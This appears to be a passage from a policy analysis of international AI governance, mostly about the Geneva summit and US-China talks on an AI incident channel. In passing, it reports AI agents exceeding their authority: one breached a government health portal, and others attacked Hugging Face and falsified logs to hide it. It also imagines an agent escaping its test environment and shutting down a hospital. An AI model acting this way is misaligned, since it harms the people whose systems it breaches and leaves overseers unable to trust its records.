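The Geneva summit has the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) names two priorities: making AI a source of prosperity for all, and ensuring that its use is trustworthy, responsible and safe. The government put Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge of carrying out the plans. It expects the main event to cost about 6 million Swiss francs.

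NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026) reports that the summit will be held back to back with AI for Good, a large annual meeting run by the International Telecommunication Union. This should make it easier for poorer countries and UN bodies to attend. Rösti wants "concrete results" and presents Switzerland as a neutral intermediary, while acknowledging that it is small beside the United States and China.

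Switzerland does not appear to have announced a separate track for a smaller group of governments or for work on catastrophic risk, though the second priority leaves room for one. Britain did something similar in 2023, when it held a smaller meeting on safety testing the day after the Bletchley Declaration. A neutral host might find it harder to choose the smaller group's members, but it could open the track to any country willing to accept a specific task, such as testing its own developers' models and sharing the results. China could then join on the same terms as everyone else, and if it refused, the others would not have to weaken their text.

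## Direct talks between Washington and Beijing

In the third design, the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, negotiate alone on one narrow subject, such as how to warn each other when an AI system causes a dangerous accident. The two governments have been trying this since November 2023, though they held no official round of AI talks between May 2024 and September 2026.

### Why two governments might agree on more than a hundred

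Suppose that any government can block a clause by objecting, and that each of a hundred governments has a 1 percent chance of doing so, independently of the others. The chance that at least one objects is 63 percent. With only two governments it is 2 percent. But if China has a 50 percent chance of objecting, the clause still fails about half the time in talks between only China and the United States. Smaller talks therefore help least when China was the main obstacle.

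Two governments can more easily choose a subject that suits them both. In the earlier example of five governments, A and E alone would still settle at 3 on testing, but E might accept much more on a different subject. Warnings about accidents are a promising subject, because each side gains if the other doesn't mistake an accident for an attack. A government that hides an accident may protect a secret, but it does not pull ahead in the race as it would by cheating on a slowdown. An agreement on accident warnings needs less punishment to enforce, which, by the reasoning of Downs and colleagues, also suggests that it requires less of each government.

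Two governments can also trade privately and accept different duties, as in Gilligan's model. They lose three things in return.

Other countries have no say in these talks, although an AI accident can reach them. VOA reports that Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, and a channel between Washington and Beijing would not have carried a warning to Canberra. When a journalist asked in September whether the talks were a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that the UN should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

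Direct talks also have no independent witnesses. Each side can publish its own version after a private meeting, whereas a summit declaration is at least a single text that dozens of governments have read.

Direct talks also depend on relations between the two countries, whereas a summit with many members can go ahead while two of them are in dispute. In August 2022, China suspended several exchanges with the United States, including talks on military safety at sea, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan.

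### Geneva and Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments when they met in San Francisco in November 2023, according to an account from Fudan University in Shanghai. The first round took place in Geneva in May 2024.

By American accounts, the talks went badly. Participants said that the Chinese side treated loss of control as a theoretical matter and turned the conversation to export controls. The Fudan account describes "in-depth discussions" of AI risks and global governance. China's foreign ministry said at the time that its delegation had also objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI, so the two sides agree that the subject came up but differ on whether it was a diversion. Officials in Beijing could easily have considered it evasive to discuss AI without discussing who may buy the chips.

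The choice of delegates may have contributed. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting "a mismatch" because Washington sent technical experts led by White House and State Department officials, while Beijing's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Officials whose job is to defend a position on chips will probably raise the subject. Brookings also describes the meeting as focused on military uses of AI, but the Fudan account does not.

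Six months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the agreement. This was already American policy, but China had earlier refused to make the same commitment, so the statement has some depth on the Chinese side, at least on paper. But neither country can inspect the other's command system. The statement also does not rule out using AI to analyse the warning signals on which a president would base the decision.

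### The revival of 2026

Alarm over Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that had shown a large jump in hacking ability, helped revive the talks. President Trump visited China in May 2026, and he and Xi agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, as Guo confirmed in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The first session would be the first of its kind under Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

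The AI discussion took place in New York on 20 September, as part of a meeting about trade. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American one. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) contains a single sentence about the AI discussion. The delegations were better matched than in Geneva because a senior economic official led each one, though neither man is an expert on dangerous models.

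Xi came to Washington a few days later. The White House announced that the two presidents had agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to use the term "super intelligence" (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). It called the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said a meeting would take place by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Chinese reports describe the same two results but use the term "AI". On 28 September, for instance, Guo spoke of an "inter-governmental dialogue on AI".

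Bessent gave the fullest American account of the plans on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". This is the closest the talks have come to the testing provisions of Bletchley and Seoul, but exchanging practices does not commit either government to test a model or stop a release. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him as saying the two countries "are establishing" the incident channel, which suggests it was not yet running.

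It is unclear whether the November round took place. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan's 聯合新聞網, states that the two sides had confirmed 27 November and were preparing the meeting through their trade consultations. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still said only that it was due that month. A confirmed date is a good sign that both governments meant to meet.

### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

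Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to advanced chips, which Chinese companies rent through data centres abroad. Beijing objected but went ahead with the meeting.

According to China's official account, reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account also includes a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, and that Washington had not yet published its own account.

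American officials made more specific claims the next day. Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Such a rule would go well beyond nuclear weapons. But no written statement released after the talks includes the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and China's account does not mention military operations. Xi's general remark is compatible with the rule Bessent described but does not confirm it.

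The rule would also need to define human involvement, since an officer who approves a hundred targets in a few minutes is involved in some sense. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, asks whether one approval would cover a whole operation or a commander would have to confirm each strike. Kitsch Liao, of the Atlantic Council's Global China Hub, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted in late November that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

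Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed that "we're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us", although in September he had been reluctant to add any. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), a report from the American broadcaster NPR, found no details of what the guardrails would contain, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. It also notes that Trump was under pressure at home over a series of technology outages.

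In Shenzhen that same week, he had declared that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. The two positions are consistent if he objects to rules from an international body more than to a bargain with one rival. If so, direct talks have a practical advantage that has little to do with the number of parties, because they may be the only format in which this American government would discuss limits.

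### What an incident channel needs

A telephone line is the easy part. Imagine that an AI agent belonging to a Chinese company escapes its test environment and shuts down the computers of an American hospital. A useful warning would have to pass through several steps:

1. The company notices what its agent has done and tells its own government.
2. Officials there decide whether the incident is serious enough to report abroad.
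3. Technical staff send details that the other side can act on, such as how the agent got in and how to block it.
4. Their American counterparts check the message and pass it to the hospital, or to the president if the danger is great enough.

Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, described most of these requirements to VOA. Both governments would first need domestic rules that make major AI companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other and probably assign technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. China's part of this work would be more demanding than anything CnAISDA, the coalition of expert bodies launched in Paris, has taken on.

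Even a strict reporting rule works only if the company knows what happened. VOA's article cites a Reuters report that the OpenAI agents behind the Hugging Face attack tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. A government cannot pass on a warning until its own companies are able to give one.

The threshold for sending a warning is the hardest thing to negotiate. Triolo expects one trigger to be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution, expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as the accidental shutdown of a hospital. The Hugging Face attack would probably meet Triolo's test, but whether it would meet Chan's depends on how one counts the economic damage. Lowering the threshold would give earlier warnings and reduce the risk that the first one arrives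 after the harm, but it would also produce more warnings, and each one may tell a rival something about what a company's newest model can do.

Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks using AI. A channel between the two governments is better suited to the first group, because a government has an obvious reason to explain an accident. But a government that ordered an attack could also use the channel to call it an accident, so the other side would want evidence, such as records of the AI agent's instructions, that the sender may be unwilling to show. Sisson thinks both leaders should learn quickly of an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

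Both governments would also have to use words in the same way. The Chinese scholar Liu Chong has proposed that they agree on shared terms for AI risks. A duty to report "loss of control" means little if one side applies the phrase to any agent that ignores an instruction and the other only to a system that nobody can shut down. Seven months after agreeing to talk, the two governments still use different names for the technology.

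None of these arrangements was public shortly before the Shenzhen meeting. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that official statements had not identified who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Governments may have kept some of the details secret, since publishing a threshold would let companies and attackers know what will go unreported.

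### How deep the results are

The table separates what both sides report having agreed from what only American officials have announced, and from what is known to be working.

| Subject | Both sides report | Only Washington reports | Known to be working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons (2024) | Humans control the decision to use them | Nothing further | No public means of checking |
| AI dialogue | Regular talks on risks | Plans to exchange testing practices | One session, in September 2026 |
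| Incident channel | Agreement to create it | Prompt, direct warnings | No public sign of staff, a threshold or an alert |
| Military AI (2026) | Nothing specific | A human in every major operation | No published rules |
| Joint guardrails | A general wish to cooperate on AI safety | An agreement to create them | No published content |

The incident channel would have real depth if it operated, because each government would have to collect information from its companies and give some of it to a rival. No summit declaration has called for that. The two governments have agreed to build the channel but have not shown that they have built it. The military rule and the guardrails are currently even shallower, because nobody could say what would count as breaking them.

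The older talks between the two countries' armed forces are an example of a working channel. The two sides met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss safety at sea and in the air. According to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting* (2026), they reviewed how each side had applied agreed rules of behaviour during the year and set the agenda for a 2027 meeting. China broke off these talks in 2022, so a regular timetable does not protect them from a political crisis. But both sides know what conduct they are reviewing, which is not yet settled in the AI talks.

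Several American experts set a low standard for success. Sam Bresnick, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks the realistic aim is for each country to explain how it sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. Sisson did not expect a breakthrough in November but thought a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, is more pessimistic. He thinks September's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. He still sees some value in talks that help each government understand the dangers.

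In Caixin, Gilad Abiri argues for talks on a more ambitious subject, what developers must do before they release a system. These talks would build on the exchange of testing practices that Bessent described. But a duty to test, or to delay a release until a model passes, would slow a company down in the race, a problem that accident warnings avoid. If McGuire is right, the two governments will not get that far soon.

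The Shenzhen meeting went ahead despite the new chip restrictions. Triolo thinks an incident channel could stay useful in tense periods if both sides can protect the sensitive information that passes through it. Keeping it useful is harder because the dialogue's leaders are also the trade negotiators, and the trade truce expires in January 2027, according to Africanews' *China pushes back against US plans for new tariffs* (2026), which also cites reports that Washington was planning new tariffs. A tariff dispute would involve the same people who are supposed to set up the channel.
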